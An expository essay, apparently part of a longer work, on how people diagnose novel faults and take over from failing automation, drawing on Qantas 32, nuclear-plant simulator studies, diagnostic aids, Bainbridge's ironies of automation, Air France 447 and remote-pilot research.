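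The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he could no longer keep track of everything that had failed, so he asked what still worked instead. In his account, he imagined building a very simple aeroplane from the parts he had left, and checked whether it had enough fuel, control, braking and lift to land.

This is close to the idea behind symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, except that the crew had to think of it during the flight. They did not learn the full extent of the damage until they were on the ground.

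They also tested their conclusions where they could. They checked how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach, and they calculated that it would stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst, and nobody was hurt.

The Qantas 32 crew had advantages that most crews don't. Five pilots were in the cockpit because a captain was checking de Crespigny that day and another captain was supervising the checker. Two could fly and work through the messages while the others calculated the landing distance or went into the cabin to look at the wing. They had plenty of fuel and a long runway nearby, and the aircraft stayed controllable. By contrast, the first officer of AI2379 had about four seconds. Qantas 32 shows what a strong crew can do with time and help, but it is famous partly because it ended well.

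Astronauts have usually had extra people on the ground to help them diagnose faults. *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009) describes how Mission Control's specialists watched the same data as the crew during space shuttle flights, often with better software, and helped the crew work out which failure had caused the others. A crew near Mars could wait more than 40 minutes for an answer, so it would have to diagnose any urgent fault itself.

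### Crews in simulators

Simulator studies can give a rough idea of how often crews get a difficult diagnosis right, which famous accidents can't show. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 runs by crews from two American nuclear plants. The crews' procedures did not fully cover what was happening. At Halden in Norway, researchers ran 14 crews through a plain and a masked version of the same fault.

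| Study | What crews had to work out | Crews that did |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | That radiation inside and outside the containment building came from one leak | 8 of 11 |
| Roth and colleagues | That water in a second cooling system came from the first one to fail | 7 of 9 |
| Roth and colleagues | That a pressuriser relief valve was leaking | 5 of 8 |
| Halden, plain | Which steam generator had a broken tube, and isolate it within 20 minutes | 13 of 14 |
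| Halden, masked | The same, within 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |

The Halden runs give the clearest comparison because both versions involved the same fault, a broken tube. This fault lets radioactive water into the steam lines, where radiation alarms normally detect it. In the masked version, a steam line also broke, and the usual radiation signals did not appear. Almost all the crews met the time limit in the plain version, but half missed it in the masked version, even though they had five more minutes. These crews had a procedure for a broken tube, so a fault with no procedure would probably be even harder.

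#### One leak or two

In the first of Roth and colleagues' scenarios, high-pressure water from the reactor circuit leaked into a low-pressure cooling system and burst a pipe in a neighbouring building. An early alarm indicated a problem in the cooling system, but it came on among many others and six of the 11 crews missed it. The other five crews noticed it and checked the system's gauges, and four of them found the problem early. Four of the six that missed the alarm found the problem only after an instructor, playing a colleague in the other building, telephoned with a strong hint or the answer. The delay mattered because nobody could isolate the leak once the pipe had burst.

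One crew that had missed the alarm worked out the answer without a call. They knew only that water was reaching a collecting tank, so they went through the drawings for everything that could drain into it. They picked a likely source, asked what harm shutting it off would do, and then did so. The leak continued. They then read back through the printed alarm record and found the alarm they had missed. Their first guess was wrong, but it did little harm because they had chosen a safe test and accepted the result.

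At the other plant, the researchers suppressed the early alarm. Five of nine crews still realised quickly that they didn't have a simple leak inside the containment building, because the building showed too few signs of one. No alarm sounds for a missing symptom, so people notice it only if they have worked out what their theory of the fault predicts.

A test can also create misleading evidence. When radiation appeared in a second cooling system, crews followed a procedure and switched part of that system from one set of pipes to another. This set off radiation alarms in the new set too, and some crews wrongly concluded that the part they had moved was leaking.

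#### Three Mile Island again

The relief-valve scenario closely resembled the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The crews had lost the water supply to their steam generators, and while they were trying to restore it, a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked. The water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell. Some 15 years after the accident, three of the eight crews did not identify the leak.

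In one of these crews, an operator called out that the level was rising fast, and the crew looked for a single cause that would explain both the level and the pressure. Within about five minutes they had closed the backup valve, and the pressure in the collecting tank stopped rising. Another crew noticed all the same signs but looked for a separate cause for each. They wondered whether a pump seal had blown, and never thought of closing the valve.

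Looking for one cause is a good habit when several things go wrong together, for the reason given earlier about three hydraulic systems failing within seconds. But it can mislead, because some emergencies involve two faults. In this scenario the water supply was lost and the valve was leaking, and the crews had to work out which symptoms the lost water supply could not explain.

#### What the crews show about newcomers

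Five of the 11 crews in the first scenario began with an implausible explanation, and three of the five later found a better one. In all three, the better explanation came from a different person than the original. Roth and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that it helps to have several people thinking about the problem.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If everyone in a crew of four is equally likely to have the better idea, there is a three in four chance that it comes from someone other than the person who made the mistake. The chance of that happening in all three crews is (3/4)³, or 42%, and for crews of five it is 51%. So the result would be unsurprising even if people found it no harder to correct their own mistakes than other people's. More people in the room may still help, because more people are thinking about the problem.

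All these crews were in a simulator, where they expected something to go wrong. A crew on an ordinary night shift would probably be slower to suspect anything unusual.

#### A fuel leak behind a computer fault

Airline pilots vary at least as much. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) reports a test of ten two-pilot A330 crews, run alongside Man4Gen, a European project on how pilots cope when they must suddenly take over automated aircraft. The flight papers listed one of the two fuel computers as out of service. Over the Atlantic the automatic fuel management failed completely, which gave the crew an obvious explanation for any strange fuel readings. The aircraft was also leaking 1.5 kg of fuel a second.

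The researchers ended each run once the crew had chosen where to divert, and calculated how much fuel would have been left on landing. The best crew would have had about 4,470 kg. Two would have had around 500 kg or less, and one would have run out before reaching the airport. The crews would have lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could leak.

The better crews knew more about how fuel systems work, compared readings from different sources and understood the limits of their checklists. Weaker crews reset the computers repeatedly, or expected a checklist to make everything clear. Mohrmann and colleagues call this "checklist bias". They found that following checklists could make the fault harder to understand, because each one changed the aircraft's set-up. They could not attribute the differences between crews directly to rank or experience.

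The researchers inferred which behaviours mattered by ranking ten crews and comparing what the better and worse ones did. With so few crews, some of those behaviours may have made no difference. The spread in fuel between crews is a more reliable finding, and it means a designer can't assume that every crew will perform like the average one.

### Aids that show evidence and aids that give answers

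A computer can help a person diagnose a fault by making the evidence easier to understand or by suggesting a diagnosis. If the fault is unlisted, the computer is more likely to display the evidence correctly than to suggest the right diagnosis.

Yoon and Hammer (1988) designed an aid for diagnosing faults that are new to the operator. Their *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis* describes a model of the system's parts that uses qualitative terms such as "higher" and "lower". The operator can enter a suspected fault into the model and see what effects it would have. The operator and the computer then search for the cause together.

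In *Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis*, Yoon and Hammer (1988) compared four kinds of help:

- predicting how the healthy system would behave
- combining scattered observations into a picture of how it was actually behaving
- pointing out where the actual and healthy behaviour differed
- pointing out where the actual behaviour differed from what the operator's own theory predicted

Combining the observations and pointing out departures from healthy behaviour improved people's diagnoses by almost a factor of two. Neither kind of help names a fault. The second is much like the residual an automatic monitor calculates, except that a person decides what it means. The reported gain did not come from helping people test their own theories, even though that sounds like the ideal remedy for fixation. This may be because such help is only useful to people who have already thought of a theory worth testing.

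NASA's experience with the shuttle also suggests that clearer evidence helps people a lot in diagnosing faults. Engineers redesigned the cockpit displays and tested them with crews from the astronaut office. In the busiest scenarios, the share of faults that crews failed to recognise dropped from 30% with the old displays to 10% with the new ones. For the faults that had been slowest to diagnose, the average time fell from almost two minutes to 76 seconds.

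Hayashi and colleagues then measured how much automatic diagnosis could help. Eight trained people handled electrical faults during simulated launches while watching the flight display for changes of colour. They used one of two systems. With Elsie, they worked out the original fault from a list of messages and found the checklist in a menu. Besi identified the fault and let them open the checklist for it directly.

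| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time saved by automatic diagnosis | About 19 seconds |
| Time saved by opening the checklist directly | About 20 seconds |
| Colour changes missed while handling a fault, Elsie | 30 |
| Colour changes missed while handling a fault, Besi | 3 |

The direct link to the checklist saved as much time as the diagnosis did and needed far less software. The drop in missed colour changes may matter more than either time saving, because it means people with less to read kept a better watch on the flight. But Besi matched each fault to an existing message and checklist, and an unlisted fault would have neither.

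A more recent experiment suggests that telling operators what is wrong and what to do helps least in the most confusing situations. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to take. In the two simpler scenarios, those with the AI reacted faster and performed better than people with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, which had an alarm flood, the AI made no measurable difference to their results.

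Prioritising the alarms did reduce errors in that scenario, but Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between the groups with and without prioritised alarms. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so this result needs repeating. The test of the AI compared only 21 people who had it with 21 who did not, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The designers had prepared for all three faults.

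### When the advice is wrong

An aid that gives wrong answers can be worse than no aid. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this in 2001 with 27 pilots flying simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that told them what to do about it, and some had neither. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that if a system may be unreliable, showing pilots the situation is safer than telling them what to do.

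One reason is that people can check a description against other evidence, while an instruction gives them less to check. The maritime students described earlier also made more mistakes with the tool that only told them what to do. But looking at the evidence takes time, which people may not have.

People also follow wrong messages even when they can see contrary evidence. In a simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. They shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal.

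Average results can hide this problem. Suppose again, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 faults are unlisted. Without an aid, operators correctly diagnose 70% of the listed faults and 40% of the unlisted ones. With the aid, they correctly diagnose 90% of the listed faults but only 20% of the unlisted ones, because the aid identifies each unlisted fault as a listed one with high confidence.

| Correct diagnoses | Without the aid | With the aid |
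|---|---|---|
| Listed faults (980) | 686 | 882 |
| Unlisted faults (20) | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 694 | 886 |

The aid is a great success for most purposes, but it has halved the operators' chance of diagnosing a novel fault, and the total doesn't show this. Buyers of such a system should ask for separate results from real operators using it on faults that its designers left out.

The Qantas crew also received unsuitable advice. The checklists on their screens included instructions to move fuel between tanks. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin and seen fuel streaming from the wing, and the crew were no longer sure that the tanks and pipes were intact, so they did not transfer the fuel. They could make that judgement because the pilot's observation gave them evidence independent of the system giving the advice.

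## Taking over from automation without warning

Diagnosing a fault can take minutes or hours, and somebody has to control the system in the meantime. On AI2379 that job passed to the first officer within seconds.

In a takeover, control passes from automation to a person. People who have been watching automation tend to respond more slowly, or less well, than people who were controlling the system all along. Researchers describe those who were watching as "out of the loop".

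### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why we should expect this. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial plants. Her argument can be summarized as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest.
2. One of those remaining tasks is to take over when something has gone wrong. This tends to require unusual actions, and so more skill than normal running does.
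3. Skill at the controls fades without practice. Knowledge of how the process behaves also develops only through use, so people who have always just watched may never acquire it.
4. A quick decision depends on knowing what the process is doing now. People build up that picture by controlling the process, and it takes time.
5. Nobody can watch attentively for a rare event for much more than half an hour.

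Therefore automation gives the operator a job that only someone already in control could do.

Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from automation doesn't get this time. She added that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and takes more into account than the person can. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

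The argument covers what happens after automation fails, but not how often it fails. Suppose manual operators mishandle 10 of 100 emergencies a year. If automation cuts the number of emergencies to 10, and operators who are out of practice mishandle 2 of them, the number mishandled still falls from 10 to 2. But automation mostly prevents the emergencies its designers foresaw, so operators may lose practice without facing any fewer novel ones.

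The third premise seems to hold better for thinking than for handling the controls. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

### Four different problems

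Poor takeovers have at least four causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | What happens at the takeover | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost situation awareness | The person doesn't know what the machine has been doing or where it is heading | Time, and a display of the current state |
| Lost skill | The person chooses the right action but performs it badly | Regular practice over months |
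| Complacency | The person has stopped checking, and misses the failure | An alarm that doesn't rely on the part that failed |
| Startle | A sudden event disrupts thinking and makes movements abrupt | A simple first action learned in advance |

In a 1993 experiment on complacency by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people did simulated flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Checking takes attention from other work, so it can be sensible to check a very reliable system only rarely, even though the word "complacency" makes this sound like a fault.

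Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden, such as a loud noise. It lasts about a second, though laboratory studies have found that it can impair thinking for up to about half a minute. Surprise is broader, because a silent event can also contradict what a person expects. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) asked 20 airline pilots to recover from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall surprised them.

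### Measuring awareness

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanking the screens and asking questions. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) used this method with 31 people who managed fuel, radios, gauges and an unreliable autopilot for 24 minutes. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of awareness.) The simulation stopped 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level.

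- Perception: is this pump on?
- Understanding: is the fuel in this tank rising or falling?
- Projection: will the tank go below its limit in the next 30 seconds?

They averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, where guessing would give three.

This method can't be used in flight, since nobody can freeze a real aircraft. Smith and colleagues also drew their questions from a bank of 91 about known parts of the task. A participant could therefore answer all of them correctly and still overlook a symptom nobody had thought to ask about, a limitation that matters more for novel emergencies. A high score also doesn't establish that the person would act well.

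The main alternative is to ask people afterwards how aware they were. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor simulated driverless cars and drones. Participants rated their awareness higher when a vest vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, with or without screens, than when they had screens alone. The vest may have improved their actual awareness. But Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which self-ratings reflected confidence, while the freeze method captured accurate knowledge, so an operator who is confidently wrong would tend to rate their own awareness highly.

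Smith and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't interrupt people, so they tried to predict the freeze scores from brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. Their simplest models predicted 36% of the variation in total scores but none of the variation in understanding. Combining separate predictions from the six sensors raised these figures to 41% and 29%.

Even these results are probably optimistic. The models had already seen data from every participant, so the test did not show how well they would work on a new operator. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring stops, so scores used for testing could be based partly on the same answers as scores used for training. Smith and colleagues say the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

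### More automation, worse failures

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested Bainbridge's problem directly. People made navigation decisions with a computer that did none, some or all of the work. Then the computer failed and they had to decide alone. Those who had used full automation were slower than those who had worked manually, and intermediate automation did less harm. People who had been watching the computer perceived the basic information about as well as the others but understood it less well. An attentive supervisor who can read every gauge may therefore still be unprepared to take over.

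Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of fewer than 20 experiments on how much work to give automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment was consistent with this.

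However, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that this trade-off did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Many of the pooled experiments used short laboratory tasks, and professionals who know their plant may follow what the automation is doing better than volunteers do. Researchers also had to plan each failure in advance, so these studies mostly measure how people cope with losing automation, not with a fault that is new to everyone.

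Christopher Wickens and colleagues have built computer models to predict how people respond to completely unexpected automation failures. The models estimate whether someone will notice a change on a display from how conspicuous it is, how far it is from where the person is looking, how busy the person is and how likely the event seems. People who haven't noticed a change within five to ten seconds will probably miss it. In one test, a model ranked three designs for a cockpit computer in the same order as experts did. Designers can use such a model to decide where to put a warning, but not to predict whether anyone will understand it.

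In a 2007 study by Mark Nikolic and Nadine Sarter of what pilots do after noticing a problem, 12 airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight with three automation-related problems. They seldom worked out fully what had gone wrong, and relied mostly on general-purpose ways of getting the aircraft back on course. Such a recovery is often the right first step, as it is in a nuclear control room, but the problem can come back if nobody then looks for the cause.

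### When the automation fails silently

Some automation failures trigger no alarm. In a partly automated car, the system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six simulated failures in which the car missed a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

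The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events, about one in seven. The average "lead time", apparently the margin left before the collision, was 1.1 seconds. Drivers did much worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first.

Some drivers had a windscreen display that drew a box round everything the car had detected. Others saw the car's planned path, both the boxes and the path, or neither.

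| Display | Change in awareness compared with no display | Change in trust compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Up 0.6 points, on ratings that averaged 5.2 | No clear change |
| Planned path | No clear change | Up 16 points, on ratings that averaged 46 |
| Both | No clear change | Up 21 points |

The results for the planned path are worrying because drivers came to trust the car even though it kept failing, and they did not rate themselves any more aware of the road. The boxes worked better, even though drivers had to notice that one was missing.

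None of the displays had a clear direct effect on how often drivers took over successfully. The analysis suggests that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware and so better able to take over. But the drivers rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating instead. They had also practised a silent failure beforehand and had reason to expect more, so someone on an ordinary commute would probably do worse.

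### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from cruise at 35,000 feet into the ocean within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. The times below come from the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA.

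| Seconds | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The left speed display soon falls from about 275 to 60 knots. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and nose-up |
| 11 | The nose is rising, and reaches 11 degrees | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
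| 13 to 20 | The warning screen lists several messages | The other pilot reads them out in a disorganised way, then asks several times for a descent |
| 31 | The left speed display is valid again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing | The pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying raises the nose, with the thrust levers fully forward |
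| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots | The pilot flying still holds the nose up |
| 97 | The aircraft is near 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns from his rest |
| 263 | The recordings end | |

The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, and the crew identified the loss of speed readings in only 11 seconds. By then the nose was already rising steeply from its cruise position of about 2.5 degrees up. Keeping the nose near that position, leaving the thrust alone and levelling the wings would probably have kept the aircraft flying safely for the 29 seconds during which the left display was wrong.

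The displays then made recovery harder. When the speed readings became invalid again, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. About half a minute later the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, which made the readings valid and restarted the warning. The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

A newcomer had helped at Three Mile Island, but the captain of flight 447 had less than three minutes, and the stall warning stopped just as he arrived. It was also unclear which of the two co-pilots had control. Five seconds before the captain came back, the co-pilot who was not flying took over the controls without announcing it, and the pilot flying took them back almost immediately, also without announcing it.

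Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had problems, and modifications had begun two days before the accident. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous training season. The accident is therefore better evidence about sudden takeovers than about unlisted faults.

Complacency is not an obvious explanation, because the crew had warned the cabin staff about turbulence four minutes earlier and changed course two minutes after that. The large, abrupt stick movements look like startle, but they could also come from a lack of practice at flying by hand in thin air, and flight recorder data can't be used to tell which. The BEA named "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), but that phrase doesn't explain why the pilots made them.

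### A British Airways A320 near Heathrow

On 6 July 2026 a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf also lost air data, while approaching Heathrow. An air data reference, a unit that supplies readings such as airspeed and altitude, failed and set off a stall warning. According to BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the crew flew on in "alternate law". This control mode, which Flight 447 had also switched to, has fewer automatic protections against stalling.

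The crew abandoned the approach, declared an urgency and flew a holding pattern while they worked through checklists, according to IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings*. During the second approach, another stall warning sounded at about 3,000 feet, and the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet during the recovery. The crew declared a Mayday and landed with no injuries or damage, as Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* reports.

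Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is still investigating. It has not said why the unit failed, whether the aircraft actually stalled or how well the crew responded, so the safe landing is no basis for judging the pilots of either flight.

Recovering from a stall usually means losing height, and flight 447 had far more height to lose than the British Airways flight. The British Airways crew had time between the first warning and the second approach to learn what still worked. Even so, the second warning came after the checklists, so a designer should not treat a takeover as finished once the person has control.

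### How long a takeover takes

The broadest figures for cars come from Bo Zhang and colleagues' 2019 review of 129 studies. Drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond. They were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something else. In a 2017 simulator study of non-urgent situations by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, individual drivers' response times ranged from about two seconds to more than 20.

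A designer who allows drivers 2.7 seconds to take over will leave many of them without enough time. For illustration, the table assumes that takeover times have a typical skewed (log-normal) distribution, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a median of 2.4, and that the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

| Time allowed | Drivers who are too late | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
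| 2.7 seconds | 41% | 81 metres |
| 5.5 seconds | 5% | 165 metres |
| 7.7 seconds | 1% | 231 metres |
| 11.3 seconds | 0.1% | 339 metres |

The published average takeover time is also too favourable in several ways. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the average excludes them. People hurry when an experiment gives them little time, so some short averages partly reflect short deadlines. Most participants know that they are in a test. Timing usually stops when the driver first steers or brakes, which may be long before the car is under stable control. On flight 447, a pilot responded quickly, but the crew did not keep the aircraft under control.

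United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow for slow drivers by normally requiring the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to stop by itself. In the illustrative distribution, about one driver in 500 would take longer than that, but the car would already be stopping instead of driving on with nobody in control.

Automation that fails silently issues no takeover request, so the designer also has to allow time for people to notice the failure. The designer should compare the time available with the total time needed to notice, understand and act, and for the machine to respond, using figures for slow people. Bainbridge drew different conclusions for different speeds of failure.

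- If the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and take over.
- If there is somewhat less time, a thoroughly practised response can buy more of it.
- If the failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

By this standard, no design should have relied on the first officer of AI2379 to respond correctly in four seconds.

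### Designing the handover

When automation hands over in a novel emergency, it can't name the fault. It can still state facts that the person needs immediately:

- what it has stopped controlling, and what it is still controlling
- which readings disagree
- what it was compensating for when it let go
- what to hold steady for the next half-minute
- how soon the system will reach a limit

On flight 447 such a message might have read: "Speeds disagree. Autopilot and automatic thrust off. Keep the nose at 2.5 degrees and leave the thrust alone." Computers could produce this from the disagreement alone, without knowing about the ice. But the message would be dangerous if the nose-angle reading were also wrong, so it should rely only on sensors independent of the suspect ones.

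Automation can hide a fault while correcting for it. In February 1985 an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level for a while, but it could not move the rudder, which would normally have corrected the uneven thrust. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was already rolling. It fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A display of how much the autopilot was correcting would have given them an earlier clue.

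Automation that hands over control in stages gives the person more time than automation that hands it over all at once. An autopilot that had lost its speed readings could hold the last good nose angle and thrust for 30 seconds while the pilots prepared to take over, provided its other sensors were still reliable. That would have covered the whole time that flight 447's left speed display was wrong. But Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual failure is hard to notice. Automation can meet both aims by signalling the problem immediately and giving up control slowly. A remote helper will usually need the longest handover, because they start out knowing less about the current situation.

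The last option is to keep the person involved before anything goes wrong. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Training people for surprise is a separate problem.

Keeping people busy is not enough to make them ready to take over. Some plants make operators write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also cited a study in which computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. In another study she cited, pilots planned further ahead in an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, apparently because it left them free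 to think. So it would be a mistake to switch off working automation during an emergency just to keep someone involved.

A better activity prepares the person for the next few minutes. The co-pilots' briefing before the captain of flight 447 left the cockpit covered turbulence, the outside temperature and a failed data connection, according to the parts the BEA quotes. In less than a minute, they could also have agreed what nose angle and thrust to hold if the autopilot disconnected in the cloud ahead.

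## How stakes, fear and competing goals shape the decision

The person or system in control must decide what to do, often before anyone knows what is wrong. People make this decision with something at stake, such as their own lives, other people's lives or their conscience. An automated system has no such stake and follows the objective its designers wrote.

Some people argue for keeping a person in charge because that person has a stake in the outcome. The strongest version of their argument is that a novel emergency requires someone to look for an option that no procedure contains. A person who will die if the search fails, or who will have to live with other people's deaths, has a strong reason to keep looking, and to break a rule or wreck an expensive machine if necessary. A machine is designed to meet only the objective it was given, so if that objective leaves out survival, the machine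 can meet it even if everyone on board dies.

The argument assumes that stakes improve decisions. They could also make decisions worse, because fear interferes with thinking.

### Shared fate

A crash would hurt an on-board pilot but not a remote one. People who worry about this difference often cite a report that remote pilots fly less aggressively when a moving cabin lets them feel the aircraft's motion. In *Remote control*, Joslin attributes the finding to numerous studies but names none.

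After discussions with psychologists, James Hing and Paul Oh, engineers at Drexel University, hypothesised that ground pilots often manoeuvre too aggressively because they don't share the drone's fate. They built a moving cockpit to test this, but had not yet tried it on pilots when they described the work in a collection that Valavanis, Oh and Piegl (2008) introduced in *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*.

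In *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues tested 16 novices, one at a time, in a cabin on the end of an industrial robot arm. Each had to steer a small drone to a target and hold it within a three-centimetre box for three seconds. In some trials the cabin tilted with the drone, and in others it stayed still and the novices had only the camera picture. Four could not do the task, so the results cover 12 people.

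| Average result | Cabin tilts | Cabin still |
|---|---|---|
| Stick movement, simulated drone (1 = fully over) | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| Stick movement, real drone | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Time to finish, simulated drone | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time to finish, real drone | 68 seconds | 67 seconds |

With the tilting cabin, people moved the stick about 22% less on the simulated drone and 13% less on the real one, but they finished no sooner. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues suggest that people who could feel the drone move took more care, as if they were on board. But the tilting gave them only information about the drone, and perhaps some discomfort after a rough command. They still had nothing to lose, because a crash would not have hurt them and a program overrode any command that took the drone too close to a wall.

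Venrooij, Lächele and colleagues (2014), in *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs*, found that motion cues improved performance in simulated gusts but made people move the stick more. Both results make sense if the cues work by giving people information, whereas a sense of shared danger would explain only the first. In calm air, people feel the effect of their own commands and hold back, and in a gust they feel the push and correct it.

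Remote driving also shows signs of both caution and aggression. Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues found that remote drivers went more slowly, but they steered more sharply round a line of cones and the car underwent more sideways acceleration.

The review *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026) also repeats the claim, citing *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators’ Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions* by Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues. Their experiment could not test the claim, because all 60 participants made decisions about a simulated drone cargo flight and none flew on board for comparison. Participants' accuracy and confidence fell as the decisions became more dangerous, though the more dangerous decisions may also have been harder.

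#### Accidents and detachment

Accident rates seem to be better evidence. Hobbs reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that in 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9 drones in accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 of its crewed aircraft.

This tenfold difference has other explanations. Drones have usually had fewer backup systems and used parts that no regulator has certified. A pilot controlling one by satellite may wait a second or more to see the effect of a command. Some control stations also make mistakes more likely. One pilot shut down the engine while trying to lower the wheels, because the two switches were next to each other. Another apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down.

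A pilot can also be right to give up an aircraft with nobody in it. Before a series of wildfire flights in 2007, NASA chose more than 280 places where its drone could make an emergency landing or crash. Destroying a drone to protect people on the ground raises the loss rate just as much as losing one through carelessness. Hobbs leaves open how sharing the aircraft's fate affects a pilot's decisions.

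The Law Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote Driving* (2026) lists "detachment" among the safety challenges of remote driving, alongside lost connections and poor situation awareness. These problems are hard to separate in practice. According to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, some companies propose that one remote supervisor look after more than 30 vehicles, so a supervisor who seems not to care about one car may be busy with another.

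Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, cites research suggesting that distance doesn't reliably protect drone operators from guilt, partly because their screens show the people below in such detail. Some of the evidence comes from operators who chose to speak publicly. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, for example, drew on books, interviews and documentaries, which can't show how common such feelings are. The research counts against the idea that remote operators have nothing at stake, but feeling guilty afterwards doesn't mean that someone decided well at the time.

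### What fear does to thinking

In 2015 Key Dismukes and colleagues reviewed research on acute stress for NASA, with airline crews in mind. They describe how anxiety pulls attention towards whatever is most threatening or conspicuous, such as a loud alarm, and away from what the person meant to check. Worry also takes up working memory, the small store that holds the information a person is using, leaving less room for comparing explanations. Well-practised skills hold up better than reasoning does. These effects can last as long as the threat does, whereas startle mostly affects the first seconds.

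In 2016, Grant Shields and colleagues pooled many experiments and found that acute stress impaired both working memory and the ability to switch to a new rule. The same year, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled experiments on decisions with uncertain outcomes and found that stressed people took more risks and chose somewhat worse, though the average effect was small.

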